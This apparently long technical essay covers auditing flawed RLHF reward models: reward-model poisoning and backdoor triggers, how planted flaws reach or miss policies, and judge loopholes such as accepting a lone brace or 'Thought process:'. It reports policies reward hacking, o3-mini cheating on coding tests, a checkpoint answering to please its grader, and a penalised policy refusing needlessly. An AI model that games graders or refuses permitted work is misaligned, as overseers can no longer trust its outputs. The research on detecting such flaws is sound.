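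Averaged over entities, the reward models preferred the planted kind of answer to the original best answer in 80 to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the sentiment. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained policies with three rounds of best-of-N sampling. In each round, the policy wrote 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model picked. They counted a flaw as having reached the policy if the planted mentions kept increasing and appeared on at least 10% of prompts after the third round. That happened in 18 of the 24 cases. In five of the other six, the share never exceeded 3%.

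| Planted preference | Reward model prefers planted answer | Planted mentions after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Antifa, positive (HH-RLHF) | 94.0% | 100% |
| Planned Parenthood, negative (HH-RLHF) | 91.9% | 75.2% |
| Antifa, negative (HH-RLHF) | 82.8% | 55.7% |
| Coca-Cola, negative (HH-RLHF) | 71.4% | 11.2% |
| Pfizer, negative (HH-RLHF) | 77.1% | 0.6% |
| Shell, negative (SHP) | 91.6% | 3% |

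The reward model's preference for criticism of Shell was stronger than its preference for criticism of Antifa, yet the Shell flaw almost never appeared in the policy. An auditor therefore can't reliably predict the policy's behavior from the reward model's preferences without also knowing the base rate, which is how often the starting model already mentions the entity as intended. The flaw reached the policy in every case where the base rate was above 5.3%. It also reached the policy in the Antifa case, where the base rate was only about 2%. With one exception, the flaw reached the policy only if the reward model preferred the planted answer at least 82.8% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues derived both thresholds from the same 24 cases, so the thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

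The 18 successes probably overstate what a flawed reward model can do alone. Baumgärtner and colleagues also put planted answers into 2.3% or 5.1% of the examples used to fine-tune the starting model. This raised the base rate before the reward model had any influence. They conclude that a flaw confined to the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean starting model already mentioned the entity often enough.

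The planted flaw did reach the policy in two 2023 studies. In *BadGPT*, a trigger word made the reward model favor wrong answers in a sentiment classification task, and in *RLHFPoison*, flipped labels made it favor longer answers. Policies often sample wrong sentiment labels and longer-than-average answers, so neither flaw depended on the policy producing a rare output.

### The policy never samples the attribute

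Training can reinforce only answers that the policy actually writes. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus for naming Norvane, and the reference policy names it in one answer in a million. A training run of 200 steps with 512 answers per step draws 102,400 answers. The chance that the brand appears even once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{102{,}400} \approx 0.097$$

if the base rate doesn't change along the way. In about nine runs out of ten, the policy would never receive the bonus, and its size would make no difference.

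One appearance is unlikely to be enough either. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many it takes. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems. The reward model was a language model that compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. Some of these judges have natural flaws, such as accepting a lone opening brace as a correct solution. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 patterns of this kind and defined a pattern's exposure as

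$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the pattern's base rate and $a$ is the share of times the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of rewarded answers showing the pattern that the policy can expect to produce per step at the start of training.

Without intervention, the policy produced any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. They appeared in 5 of 76,800 answers during a full training run against a judge that other researchers had seen a policy exploit, and the policy learned none of them. Lyu and colleagues then raised the patterns' base rates by mixing them into the starting model's fine-tuning data, without changing the judges. After this, the policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems.

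The pattern with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12 runs, while the pattern the judge accepted most often did so in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. The policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before that pattern visibly spread, meaning its rate rose by at least five percentage points. If the Norvane run required as many rewards, and the brand's rate grew little at first, the brand's base rate would have to be at least about 0.2% for it to spread. An attribute with a base rate of 0.01% would appear around ten times and probably not spread.

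A comparison between reward models can also fail if the policy never samples the flaw. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) ran GRPO against a judge with and without defenses. The runs had similar results because the policy, which had only half a billion parameters, never discovered the flaw that remained in the undefended judge. Comparing only the trained policies therefore could not show whether the defenses worked.

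DPO removes this obstacle because it trains on answers already in the comparison data, so the policy doesn't have to write them first. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues used DPO in 2024 to plant harmful triggered behavior by poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons. That is a tenth of Rando and Tramèr's threshold for PPO, although the two studies may have measured success differently.

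Even with DPO, a policy can learn the planted preference without acting on it much. In the DPO experiments in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. After training, one model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and another did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. On new prompts, though, the models produced the planted behavior much less reliably. The paper suggests this happens because DPO optimizes the relative preference between two answers. If training raises the planted answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million and pushes the alternative below that, the policy prefers the planted answer but will still almost never write it. An auditor who can compute probabilities may therefore find a flaw that sampling misses.

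### The training prompts lack the trigger

If no training prompt contains a flaw's trigger, the policy is in effect trained against a clean reward model, no matter how strongly the flaw reverses scores when the trigger is present.

Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold is specific to pipelines that reuse the prompts from the comparison data for PPO. They assume the developer does this, as Anthropic's researchers had suggested in 2022, so the poisoned prompts, with the secret word attached, come up again during policy training. If the developer had collected fresh prompts, the secret word would almost certainly have been missing, and even 10% poisoned labels would have given the policy nothing to learn from.

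Because PPO reuses the prompts, raising the share of poisoned labels from 0.5% to 5% both strengthens the flaw in the reward model and multiplies the triggered prompts in PPO by ten. If PPO makes one pass over the data and the policy writes one answer per prompt, it writes 212 answers to triggered prompts at 0.5% and about 2,100 at 5%. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, patterns spread only after at least 234 rewards. The algorithms and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but 212 answers may have been too few for the flaw to reach the policy.

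Two passes at 3% expose the policy to more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, yet they had a weaker effect, so the number of triggered prompts can't be the only factor. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoned share matters more than the absolute number of triggered prompts. This may be because the reward model trained at 3% was less thoroughly reversed. Separating the effect of the reward model from that of the number of triggered prompts would require holding the reward model fixed and varying only how many PPO prompts contain the trigger.

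Arbitrary strings are the triggers most likely to be missing from policy training, because a common phrase such as "this weekend" would appear in fresh prompts by chance.

### The KL penalty outweighs the bonus

Even if the policy samples the attribute regularly, the KL penalty can keep it rare. By the log-odds formula, a bonus $b$ that is independent of the rest of the reward brings an attribute to half of the optimal policy's answers only if

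$$b \geq \beta\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is again the base rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, an attribute at 1% needs a bonus of 0.46 points, and one at one in a million needs 1.38 points.

More training doesn't overcome this kind of attenuation, because the attribute is rare even in the optimal policy. An auditor with several checkpoints can therefore roughly tell the causes apart. If the attribute's rate rose a little and then leveled off, the penalty is a plausible cause. If the rate was still climbing at the last checkpoint, that suggests training ended too soon.

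A KL penalty can't explain the failures in Lyu and colleagues' runs, since they trained without one. It may have contributed to Rando and Tramèr's gap, since they used one and tuned its strength to stop the policy from producing degenerate text. Their objective also rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text well, which would further limit how much the policy changed.

### Other parts of the reward oppose the attribute

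If answers with the attribute tend to be worse in other ways, the policy loses elsewhere what it gains from the bonus.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested constant biases of this kind. They used a language model to grade answers against a written rubric and added 0.5 points whenever a second model detected a chosen attribute. The attributes were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against each biased score on two datasets, one on instruction following and one on health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings.

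Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how each attribute related to the rest of the reward during the first 60 steps, before the policy had begun to exploit any bonus. They divided the attribute's odds of appearing in answers that did the task well by its odds of appearing in answers that did not. A ratio below 1 means that the attribute tended to accompany failure.

| Attribute and dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
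|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format, instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words, health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings, health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

In the three settings with the lowest ratios, exploitation began at step 301 or later, while in the other three it began by step 116. The order within each dataset stayed the same with bonuses of 0.3 or 1.0 points, although larger bonuses sped up discovery. Six runs can show only a correlation, and an attribute that accompanies failure may also be rarer to begin with.

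In the two remaining settings, blessings on the instruction data and the fixed format on the health data, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the attributes were too rare there and that the policy would have needed many more steps. On health questions, the policy did find the bonus for blessings, and faster than any other, presumably because wishing someone well suits a medical answer.

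GRPO adds opposition of its own by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. When a judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. On Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was about 0.7.

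Rejected answers lose probability, so a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If a judge accepts a lone brace half of the time, the brace beats the average answer on hard problems and spreads, but on easy problems it does worse than an honest attempt and training removes it. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of training runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, only the policy trained on the hard problems exploited the judge, and in no pair did only the policy trained on the easy problems do so. The two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

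A flaw can also fail to spread because the policy exploits a different one. Ten patterns on the hard problems had an exposure above 1.92 and still failed to spread. In nine of those cases, a pattern with a higher exposure had taken over the same run. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern, another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. A developer who repairs one flaw may therefore discover the next only by training again.

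### Training stops early

In Wang, Hao and colleagues' runs, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. If every run had stopped at step 200, the policy would have looked clean in five of the eight settings instead of two.

Lyu and colleagues found that the step at which the first flaw took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. They recorded time windows for later runs in advance, and all nine runs where the predicted pattern took hold first fell inside them. Even if a judge accepted all 14 patterns, the untouched policy's total exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that took hold first. If the relationship held at exposures that low, exploitation might take up to 20,000 steps, far longer than their 300-step runs.

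A policy may take a long time to learn the rewarded behavior even after it has discovered the bonus. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B outright to use the planted format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other attributes. During training on the instruction data, the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% prevalence, and changing the bonus made almost no difference. GRPO divides scores by their spread within a group, which may have canceled much of the effect of a larger bonus.

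In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment, stopping training early would have hidden the rise in planted negative mentions of Coca-Cola. Before best-of-N training, the top-ranked answer contained such a mention for 0.8% of prompts. The share rose to 1.1% after one round, 4.1% after two and 11.2% after three. An auditor who tested the policy on 500 prompts after the first round would expect five or six such answers, compared with four before training, and could not tell that anything had changed.

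### What a clean policy rules out

A reward model can have a flaw even when an auditor's test finds none in the policy trained against it. The test result applies only to one starting model, trained on one set of prompts for a certain time. Changing the starting model, the prompts, the training time or the test can reveal a flaw.

Lyu and colleagues trained policies against a judge built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using the same hard problems and three starting models that differed only in how often they produced each pattern. Only one of the three policies learned to exploit the judge. An auditor given either of the other two would have had no reason to suspect that the judge accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 37% of problems.

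A clean policy is still good evidence against a large flaw if the starting model's responses to the training prompts often had the attribute that the flaw rewards, because a long training run should have amplified that attribute. For example, a clean policy is good evidence against a strong bonus for length. It is very little evidence against a bonus for a brand that the starting model never mentions, or against a flaw whose trigger never appeared in the training prompts.

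Sometimes a developer can predict that a known flaw will stay hidden. Lyu and colleagues examined another judge, Qwen3.8-27B, and found that it accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and one other pattern on 0.4%. Even with the starting models that produced these patterns most often, the exposure would have been below 0.17, so they did not train policies against this judge. The flaw would still matter to a policy that gave such answers much more often.

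A developer who can run new training jobs can make a clean result more informative by first raising the base rate of a suspected attribute. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, planted patterns made up only 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the policy later exploited the judge in all six. The developer has to suspect the attribute already, so this method can't reveal a flaw that nobody has thought of. It also puts the attribute into the policy before reinforcement learning begins, so the developer has to check whether the attribute becomes more common during that training, because its presence in the trained policy wouldn't by itself be evidence of a flaw.

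## Why a policy's behavior can point to the wrong flaw

Suppose that a policy names the kettle brand Norvane in 10% of its answers about kettles before reinforcement learning and 60% afterward. The reward model might have a flaw that adds points for the brand, but it might instead reward good answers that happen to mention Norvane, penalize length, or give a brand bonus too small for anyone to call a flaw. The policy might also have learned from documents in its training data to expect its graders to favor the brand. These cases call for different fixes, but they can look the same to an auditor who sees only the policy.

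### A sound reward model can spread a habit

In their main experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model that had learned to favor the word "AI", and the policy came to use the word in every answer. To test whether the reward model's bias was necessary for this, they replaced that model with four public reward models that had not been trained on their data. All four do well on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons.

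All four reward models usually scored the answer without the keyword higher on the matched pairs that had exposed the flawed reward model's bias. But when Hahm and colleagues used each of these models for best-of-N sampling from their original starting model, the keyword became more common as N grew.

| Reward model | Matched pairs where the "AI" answer won | Score difference for "AI", matched pairs | Score difference for "AI", starting model's own answers |
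|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.5 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

The signs differ because matched pairs isolate the keyword's effect, whereas the starting model tended to use the keyword in its better answers. Skywork-Reward subtracted about 4.5 points for the keyword, yet answers containing it still scored 31 points higher on average, so the accompanying quality must have been worth roughly 36 points. An auditor who inferred a bonus from the keyword's spread would get even the sign of the keyword's effect wrong.

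Hahm and colleagues also built a control in which answer quality was unrelated to the keyword "AI". They fine-tuned a new starting model on answers of similar quality with and without the keyword, had it write answers for a new comparison dataset, and trained a new reward model on that dataset. In 5.74% of the comparisons, only the chosen answer contained the keyword, and in 9.21%, only the rejected answer did. Best-of-N sampling did not make the keyword more common.

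The paper concludes that the keyword spreads only if it is linked to quality, but its results don't fully support this. In the clean starting models, which had no such link, the keyword still became somewhat more common under PPO with the biased reward model. The control also changed two things at once, because the new reward model learned from comparisons that slightly favored answers without "AI".

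Best-of-N sampling with those clean models is a better-matched comparison. The same reward model, SARM, selected the answers, but the keyword did not spread. The difference therefore came from the starting model.

The kettle policy could be in the same position. Suppose the reference policy learned about kettles mostly from one excellent buyer's guide that recommends Norvane. Only its careful answers name the brand, so training against any competent reward model will make the brand more common. An audit of the reward model would correctly find no bonus for the brand. Replacing the reward model with another good one wouldn't help, so the developer would have to change the starting model or deliberately penalize the brand.

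### A penalty on one attribute can change another

In their length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward, but the most damaging effect was on something the new rule did not score. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and scored its answers with the same Skywork model used in the keyword test. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens and made four 600-step runs, each with its own random seed, at each of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. The $\lambda = 0$ runs produced the comparison policies.

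| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Stated confidence is the probability the policy gave that its answer to an open question was right. At $\lambda = 8$, stated confidence also predicted less accurately which answers were right. The changes in accuracy and confidence are statistically significant at $\lambda = 8$ but borderline at best at $\lambda = 4$.

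Lamparth and colleagues describe reward bias substitution, in which correcting for one bias redirects optimization onto a correlated one. They explain that reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones. Hedging also takes tokens, so a length penalty further discourages it.

Lamparth and colleagues' figures are stronger evidence of the side effect than of this explanation. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. About four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the reward model relied more on stated confidence when scoring the penalized policies' answers. They also used only one reward model, one starting model and one training dataset.

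A length penalty could also produce the Norvane habit. The careful kettle answer scores 3, and the thin answer that recommends Norvane outright scores 2. If they have 150 and 50 tokens, a penalty with $\lambda = 4$ lowers their scores to −3 and 0. The thin answer then wins 95% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, although no part of the reward concerns brands. An auditor might blame a brand bonus, but questions about other products could expose the mistake, since a length penalty would also shorten answers about running shoes.

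Known correlations don't reliably predict which behaviors a flaw in the reward will change. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty would increase sycophancy. In the training runs, the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without the penalty and 60% of the time at $\lambda = 8$. The two tests measure different kinds of sycophancy, though, and the starting model already switched 65% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

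The side effect may also depend on the setup. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested the same form of penalty with PPO, using other policies and another reward model. Miao and colleagues found that the penalized policy was too cautious and refused requests needlessly, though they showed this only through examples. If the same form of penalty can accompany overconfidence in one policy and overcaution in another, an auditor can't rely on a fixed list of symptoms and causes.

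### Small changes in reward and large changes in policy

An auditor may name the right attribute and still badly misjudge how strongly the reward model favors it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can abruptly change the best policy.

Xu models writing as choosing one token after another. The proofs assume that the sets of possible texts and tokens are compact, that the next state depends continuously on the current one, and that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length meets the first two conditions. The results about abrupt change also assume that the policy maximizes the reward exactly, with no KL penalty.

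The value of a choice is the total discounted reward that follows if all later choices are optimal. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, no value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the values are stable. The policy, however, depends on which value is largest. It is also stable if one choice is strictly best and remains so under all nearby rewards. But if two choices tie for best, a tiny bonus for either makes it the only optimal choice, and the policy must switch to it.

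Suppose two answers to a question about kettles tie for the highest score, 3, and only one of them names the brand Norvane. Without a KL penalty, any mixture of the two is optimal, including a policy that never names Norvane. If the reward model adds 0.001 to the Norvane answer, the only optimal policy names Norvane every time. An auditor who saw the policy switch from never naming the brand to always naming it would suspect a large bonus, while someone auditing the reward model might dismiss 0.001 points as noise.

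Ties are common with pass-or-fail rewards, where all correct answers earn the same score. A reward model that outputs a decimal number will seldom produce an exact tie. Penalties in the training objective also soften the jump. Xu shows this for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many choices. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the optimal policies for rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bonus, then

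$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;\le\;\frac{\lVert r_1-r_2\rVert_\infty}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The left side is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of next tokens. The norm on the right is the largest difference between the two rewards. A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has the same smoothing effect as an entropy bonus of that strength, because the penalty equals the bonus plus a fixed adjustment toward what the reference policy already does.

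If we treat a whole answer as a single choice, as the log-odds formula does, $\gamma$ drops out. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.01 points can then change an attribute's rate by at most 5 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value that Hahm and colleagues used for PPO, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. For an attribute with a base rate of 1%, the log-odds formula gives an optimal rate of 1.1% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.6% with $\beta = 0.001$. The KL penalty makes the optimal rate change smoothly with the reward instead of jumping, but when the penalty is weak, a tiny change in reward can still change the rate greatly.

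It's less clear how often such cliffs occur in real training. Much of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader checked only whether the tests passed, but not when the grader penalized cheating. This fits Xu's broader claim that policies exploit incomplete rewards, but it doesn't test the effect of small changes, because the stricter grader presumably gave cheating answers a much lower score. Real policies may also stop well short of the optimum, as the clean policies trained by Hahm and colleagues did.

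Different rewards can also lead to the same policy. Without a KL penalty, if the best answer leads every other answer by a full point, changing each score by less than half a point doesn't change the optimal policy. With a KL penalty, the optimal policies usually differ, but a sample of answers may not show the difference. For an attribute with a base rate of 20% and $\beta = 0.05$, a half-point bonus leads the optimal policy to show the attribute in 99.98% of answers, and a full-point bonus brings the rate even closer to 100%. In either case, an auditor who read 500 answers would most likely find the attribute in all of them.

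Measurements of trained policies confirm that a flaw and the corresponding habit can differ in strength. Hahm and colleagues trained three more reward models on their flawed comparisons, using methods meant to reduce reliance on incidental features. InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict the labels, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds comparisons that include answers to unrelated prompts.

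| Reward model | Matched pairs where the "AI" answer won | Highest keyword rate under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

An auditor who ranked the four reward models by their policies' behavior would get the order wrong. InfoRM favored the keyword more consistently than the ordinary reward model did, yet its policy used the keyword far less. RRM favored it least, but its policy used it more than InfoRM's policy did. The InfoRM and RRM policies also improved less overall, with win rates of 0.64 and 0.70 against the starting model, compared with more than 0.9 for WARM. Their low keyword rates may partly reflect this weaker optimization.

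### Policies that act on what they believe the grader rewards

The explanations so far attribute a policy's behavior to the scores it received. A capable model may also learn facts about how developers grade it and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader and conditions its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards.

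In one example, a user asks a late training checkpoint for a random odd number, but an apparently stray block of metadata shows a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and returns 4.

Such written reasoning is suggestive, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the belief by fine-tuning the model on synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks written as if some claim about the grader were true. They then measure how much the model's behavior changes.

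Instilling one belief would not be enough. If a policy reads that graders reward naming Norvane and then names it more often, it may have concluded that users want the brand too, or the documents may simply have made the name more familiar. So Højmark and colleagues train two copies on opposite claims and set the grader against another authority. Applied to the brand, one copy would read that the grader rewards naming Norvane while the company's leadership wants no brand named. The other copy would read the reverse. For a feature $f$ and its opposite $\neg f$, the grader gap is

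$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ marks what the documents claim the grader rewards, and $D$ marks what they claim the other authority prefers. If the copies named Norvane in 70% and 20% of answers, the gap would be 50 points. A policy that had merely acquired a fixed habit of naming the brand would do so equally often in both copies, for a gap of about zero.

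Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They used three harmless features of coding style, such as whether a program builds a list with a loop or with Python's more compact list comprehension. The opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat.

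They take this as a sign that training made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically. But a later checkpoint might also absorb the documents more thoroughly, which would enlarge an existing preference for the grader without creating a new one. The flat gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, because a model that gave those authorities equal weight would show no gap however well it absorbed the documents.

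The method also changed results on tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents had said the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task at all costs, while the early checkpoint's depended on this much less.

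Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to exploit flaws in their rewards. The one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less in the one based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had internalized the exploits less strongly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the authority it had learned to please. Because even the unmodified model had a gap of 33 points, an auditor needs a baseline before treating a positive gap as a finding.

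A reward-seeking policy can lead an auditor to report a flaw that the reward model doesn't have, or to miss one that it does. The policy may recommend Norvane because its training data included claims that graders like the brand, even if the real reward model gives the brand no bonus. It may also stop recommending Norvane if it suspects that the test penalizes advertising, which would hide a real bonus.

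A policy that exploits a flaw isn't necessarily a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. It may have learned to do this as a narrow habit, without representing the grader.

### Controls that narrow the cause

Suppose a researcher plants a flaw and finds that the trained policy names Norvane in 60% of its kettle answers. The rival explanations predict different results from four checks:

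| Explanation | Does the reference policy name Norvane as often? | Does the comparison policy? | Does another starting model pick up the habit? | Do matched pairs favor Norvane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planted flaw is a bonus for Norvane | No | No | Yes, if its base rate is high enough | Yes |
| The habit predates reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Good answers happen to name Norvane | No | Yes | No | No |
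| The planted flaw rewards something else, such as brevity | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| The policy believes that graders like Norvane | No | Probably | Perhaps | No |

To check whether a habit predates reinforcement learning, the auditor asks the trained policy and the reference policy the same kettle questions and compares how often each names Norvane. If the reference policy already named it 60% of the time, this round of training didn't create the habit. If the reference policy named it only 10% of the time, something in training raised the rate, but the comparison doesn't show what.

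Comparison with a policy trained without the planted flaw rules out effects that training would have produced anyway, including the spread of a brand through good answers and the effects of the reward model's natural flaws. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang and colleagues, which found that the Skywork reward model used in the length experiment scored answers about 2.5 points higher when they contained invented supporting details. That flaw can't have caused the fall in open-question accuracy without the length penalty, because policies trained against the same reward model with no length penalty ($\lambda = 0$) kept their accuracy at 56%. Without this comparison, an investigator could easily blame the natural flaw for the fall.

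Training with several random seeds helps avoid mistaking chance differences between runs for the effect of a flaw. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% confidence interval for average open-question accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Each policy answered 1,000 questions, so sampling error can't explain an interval that wide, and the four runs must have differed considerably. If a planted flaw had no effect, a single flawed run would still show more of the habit than a single comparison run half of the time. With two runs of each kind, both flawed runs would show more of it than both comparison runs one time in six, and with four of each, all the flawed runs would show more than all the comparison runs only one time in 70.

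Training a different starting model against the same reward model rules out explanations peculiar to the first, such as its having learned about kettles from a guide that recommends Norvane. SARM spread the keyword with one starting model but not with two others, which shows how much the starting model can matter. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any correction to a reward model with at least two reference policies of different lineages, while tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If the habit appears in both policies, the reward model is more likely to be the cause. If it appears in only one, the other may have named Norvane too rarely to receive the bonus.

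Scoring the same answer with and without a suspected feature can rule out a flaw the reward model doesn't have. If adding the brand doesn't change the score, a brand bonus is unlikely and a length penalty becomes more plausible. The answers have to be matched. If Hahm and colleagues had compared only the average scores of the starting model's own answers with and without "AI", they would have wrongly concluded that all four outside reward models favored the keyword.

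Even together, these checks may not show whether good answers happen to name Norvane or the policy believes that graders like the brand. In either case, the comparison policy will probably name Norvane too, and matched pairs will show no bonus. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can check whether the reference policy's better answers name Norvane more often than its worse ones, or fine-tune two copies of the policy on opposite claims about the grader.

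Someone outside the company can often compare the policy only with the reference policy, and only if the developer has released both models. A rise from 10% to 60% would show that the habit grew during later training, but it would rule out only one of the table's five explanations.

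## Searching a trained policy for signs of a flawed reward model

Matched pairs and comparison policies can test whether a reward model favors Norvane, but only after somebody has thought of Norvane. An auditor who has no suspect must search for one. The possible searches need different kinds of access and find different kinds of flaw:

| Search | What the auditor needs | What comes out | Flaws it can find |
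|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers | A sample of answers, preferably with their reward scores | Descriptions of recurring habits | Constant biases that already show in many answers |
| Questioning the policy | A chat window or programming interface (API) | Odd behaviors, sometimes with an explanation from the policy | Flaws that the auditor's questions happen to bring out |
| Searching for a trigger | The policy's weights and a way to score the bad behavior | A candidate trigger | Triggered flaws that reached the policy |
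| Comparing token scores | Next-token scores from the policy and the reference policy | A list of words that training made likelier | Flaws tied to particular words or subjects |
| Tracing a habit inside the company | Usage data, training records and reward signals | The reward signal responsible | Flaws whose effects somebody has noticed |

### Reading the answers

An auditor can read what the policy writes and look for habits. Baldo and colleagues automated this with Dynalize, a method that runs during the policy's training. Every five steps, a separate language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 answers from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, along with each answer's reward model score and whether that score beat the average for the prompt. GLM 5.2 then describes a bad habit that the high-scoring answers share, if it can cite examples from at least two prompts. A smaller language model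 checks all later answers for these habits, and each match lowers the policy's reward by half a point.

Baldo and colleagues tried this on two tasks, clinical counseling, where the policy wrote a counselor's next reply to a patient, and creative writing, where it wrote short stories. Each run lasted 200 steps and produced 102,400 answers, of which GLM 5.2 read a little over 1%. For each task, Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy on the reward model's score alone.

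GLM 5.2 listed 20 habits in counseling and 15 in creative writing. The counseling habits included asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options, breaking up sentences with dashes, and telling patients what they had realized before they said so themselves. More than 90% of the final replies from the policy without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. That average had almost tripled during training, so the starting model must already have averaged more than one habit per reply, and training amplified them.

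Some habits spread especially far when nothing penalized them. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The policy's written reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. By the end of training, 59% of the reasoning in the creative writing task named the online forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%.

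A reader has no reason to object to a single reply that begins with "Okay", so an auditor has to compare answers to many prompts to see the problem. With Dynalize running, "Okay" spread in the same way until GLM 5.2 described a habit that covered it. None of the 15 creative writing habits has "galactic" in its title. The closest is "Overblown cosmic-scale power creep". Baldo and colleagues had told GLM 5.2 to describe only flaws that a judge could recognize in one answer, which probably made it harder to name a theme that becomes a problem only through repetition.

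The list of 20 overstates what GLM 5.2 discovered. Its instructions gave stacked questions, formulaic openings, padding and templated structure as typical flaws, so it did not discover those unaided. A second pass was supposed to remove duplicates, but five of the 20 counseling habits still concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for.

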